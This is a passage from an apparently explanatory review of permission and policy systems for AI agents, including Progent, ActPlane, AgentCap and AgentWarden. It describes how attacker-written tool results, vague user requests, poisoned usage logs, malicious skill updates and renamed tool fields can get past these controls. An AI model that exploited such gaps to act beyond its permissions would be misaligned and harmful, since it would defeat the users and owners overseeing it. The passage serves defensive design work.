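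SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. In a test, this removed 88.56% of the over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded. SkillScope's main weakness is that it can check only behaviour that appears in the skill's files or trial runs, so a skill whose harmful part lies in outside software could pass.

### Models that write rules for each task

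A model can write rules for tasks that no administrator foresaw, and Progent uses one to do this. An attacker may have written the latest tool result. To make manipulation harder, the model first decides, without seeing that result, whether the rules might need to change. It reads the result only if they might.

An attacker who misleads the model still needs the user to approve any added permissions, though a careless user may do so. A vague request can weaken this protection because Progent normally accepts the first policy automatically. If the user says "sort out the bills" and the first policy lets the assistant pay anyone, an attacker doesn't need added permissions to have a payment sent to them.

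ActPlane also uses models to write rules. GPT-5.5 turned all 607 suitable instructions from the 64 projects into valid rules, for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. Valid rules can still be wrong, though. In the compliance test, where Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules, some were too narrow and missed violations, and others were so broad that they disrupted permitted work.

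ActPlane limits the harm from such mistakes with a form of attenuation. An agent may add rules for itself and its helpers while it works, but it can't weaken the rules in force before it started. An attacker who controls the agent could stop it from adding useful restrictions, but the owner's rules would remain.

### Hand-written and generated policies compared

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their hand-written policies for AgentCap with model-generated policies for Progent. On AgentDojo's clean tasks, AgentCap kept 78.35% utility and Progent 68.04%. Under attack, the figures were 74.88% and 59.64%. These results must be for GPT-4o, although the model isn't named beside them, because the paper elsewhere gives 74.88% as AgentCap's result with GPT-4o.

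Of the 97 clean tasks, the agent completed 76 with AgentCap, 66 with Progent and 79 with no protection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap accepts any value that trusted information supports.

This is weak evidence that people write better policies than models do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their own system, in a single run, after reading the tasks. The two systems also work differently, so a model writing AgentCap policies might have done just as well. In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found that Progent hardly reduced utility, and nobody has explained the difference. Still, the comparison suggests a plausible weakness in generated rules. A model that writes "pay €480" after reading a request may block the correct payment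 when the invoice turns out to be for €485.

### Systems that learn from logs

AgentWarden is meant to learn which tools each type of task needs from a record of earlier sessions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and adjusts them to earn a higher score. The score for a session is

*R* = *U* − 0.3(1 − *S*) − 5*B*,

where *U* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, *S* is the share of the visible tools that the agent uses, and *B* is the number of calls that AgentWarden blocks. A successful session that uses one of 15 visible tools scores 0.72, and one that uses its only visible tool scores 1. A single blocked call costs five times as much as a success earns.

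In production tests, both trained versions of the policy chose the same single tool, a memory search, for every type of task. AgentWarden detected the failure and went back to preset, human-written rules. Sidik and Rokach blame the simulated training, which assumed that agents use a fixed share of the tools they can see. The heavy penalty for blocked calls may have contributed, since it encourages the policy to show only tools that never get blocked. Sidik and Rokach had planned to retrain the policy on real sessions, so AgentWarden doesn't yet show whether learning from real logs works.

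Even a policy trained on real logs could be wrong about which tools the assistant needs. If the firm files a tax return once a year, the policy may treat the filing tool as unnecessary. An attacker could also make a powerful tool look necessary by repeatedly steering the assistant towards it in tasks that appear to succeed. AgentWarden guards against the worst cases with fixed limits that training can't change. For instance, it never shows the assistant the tool for starting other agents, even if the learned policy would allow it.

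### When tools change and rules don't

A correct rule can stop working when the tool it governs is updated. Suppose the bank renames the payment tool's `recipient` field to `payee`. A rule that allows payments only when `recipient` is on the supplier list no longer matches anything, so under default denial the assistant can't pay any bills. A rule that forbids payments to certain recipients may also stop matching, and if a broader rule allows payments, the forbidden ones will go through unnoticed.

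An update can also add powers without changing any names. If the email tool can now attach files, old rules about the recipient and message text will still work, but they won't cover the attachments.

Skills carry the same risk, and Pan and colleagues warn that a developer could publish a harmless version first and a malicious update later. A digital signature doesn't prevent this because, as Metere (2026) points out in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, it shows who endorsed a skill, not whether the skill behaves as its manifest describes. He proposes keeping a skill fixed during a session and verifying any changed version again before the next one. Until a skill passes, a person would have to approve every action that can't be undone. This is a sound default, but frequent updates would bring back the many approval requests that people tend to grant with little scrutiny.

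Generated rules are less likely to go out of date because Progent's model writes them from the current list of tools for every task, although an organisation's fixed policies can still become outdated. Learned rules may be the most likely to go out of date. AgentWarden's policy chooses among 17 tools, so it can't make a decision about a new one until someone retrains it.

The host can catch many of these changes automatically if it stores each MCP tool's description and expected arguments and suspends any tool that no longer matches its stored copy. Someone at the firm would then review the change and rerun the owner's example payments and emails through the rules before switching the tool back on. This wouldn't catch a server that changes what a tool does but leaves its description alone, so the bank should also enforce the limits that are most dangerous to breach, such as the cap on payments.
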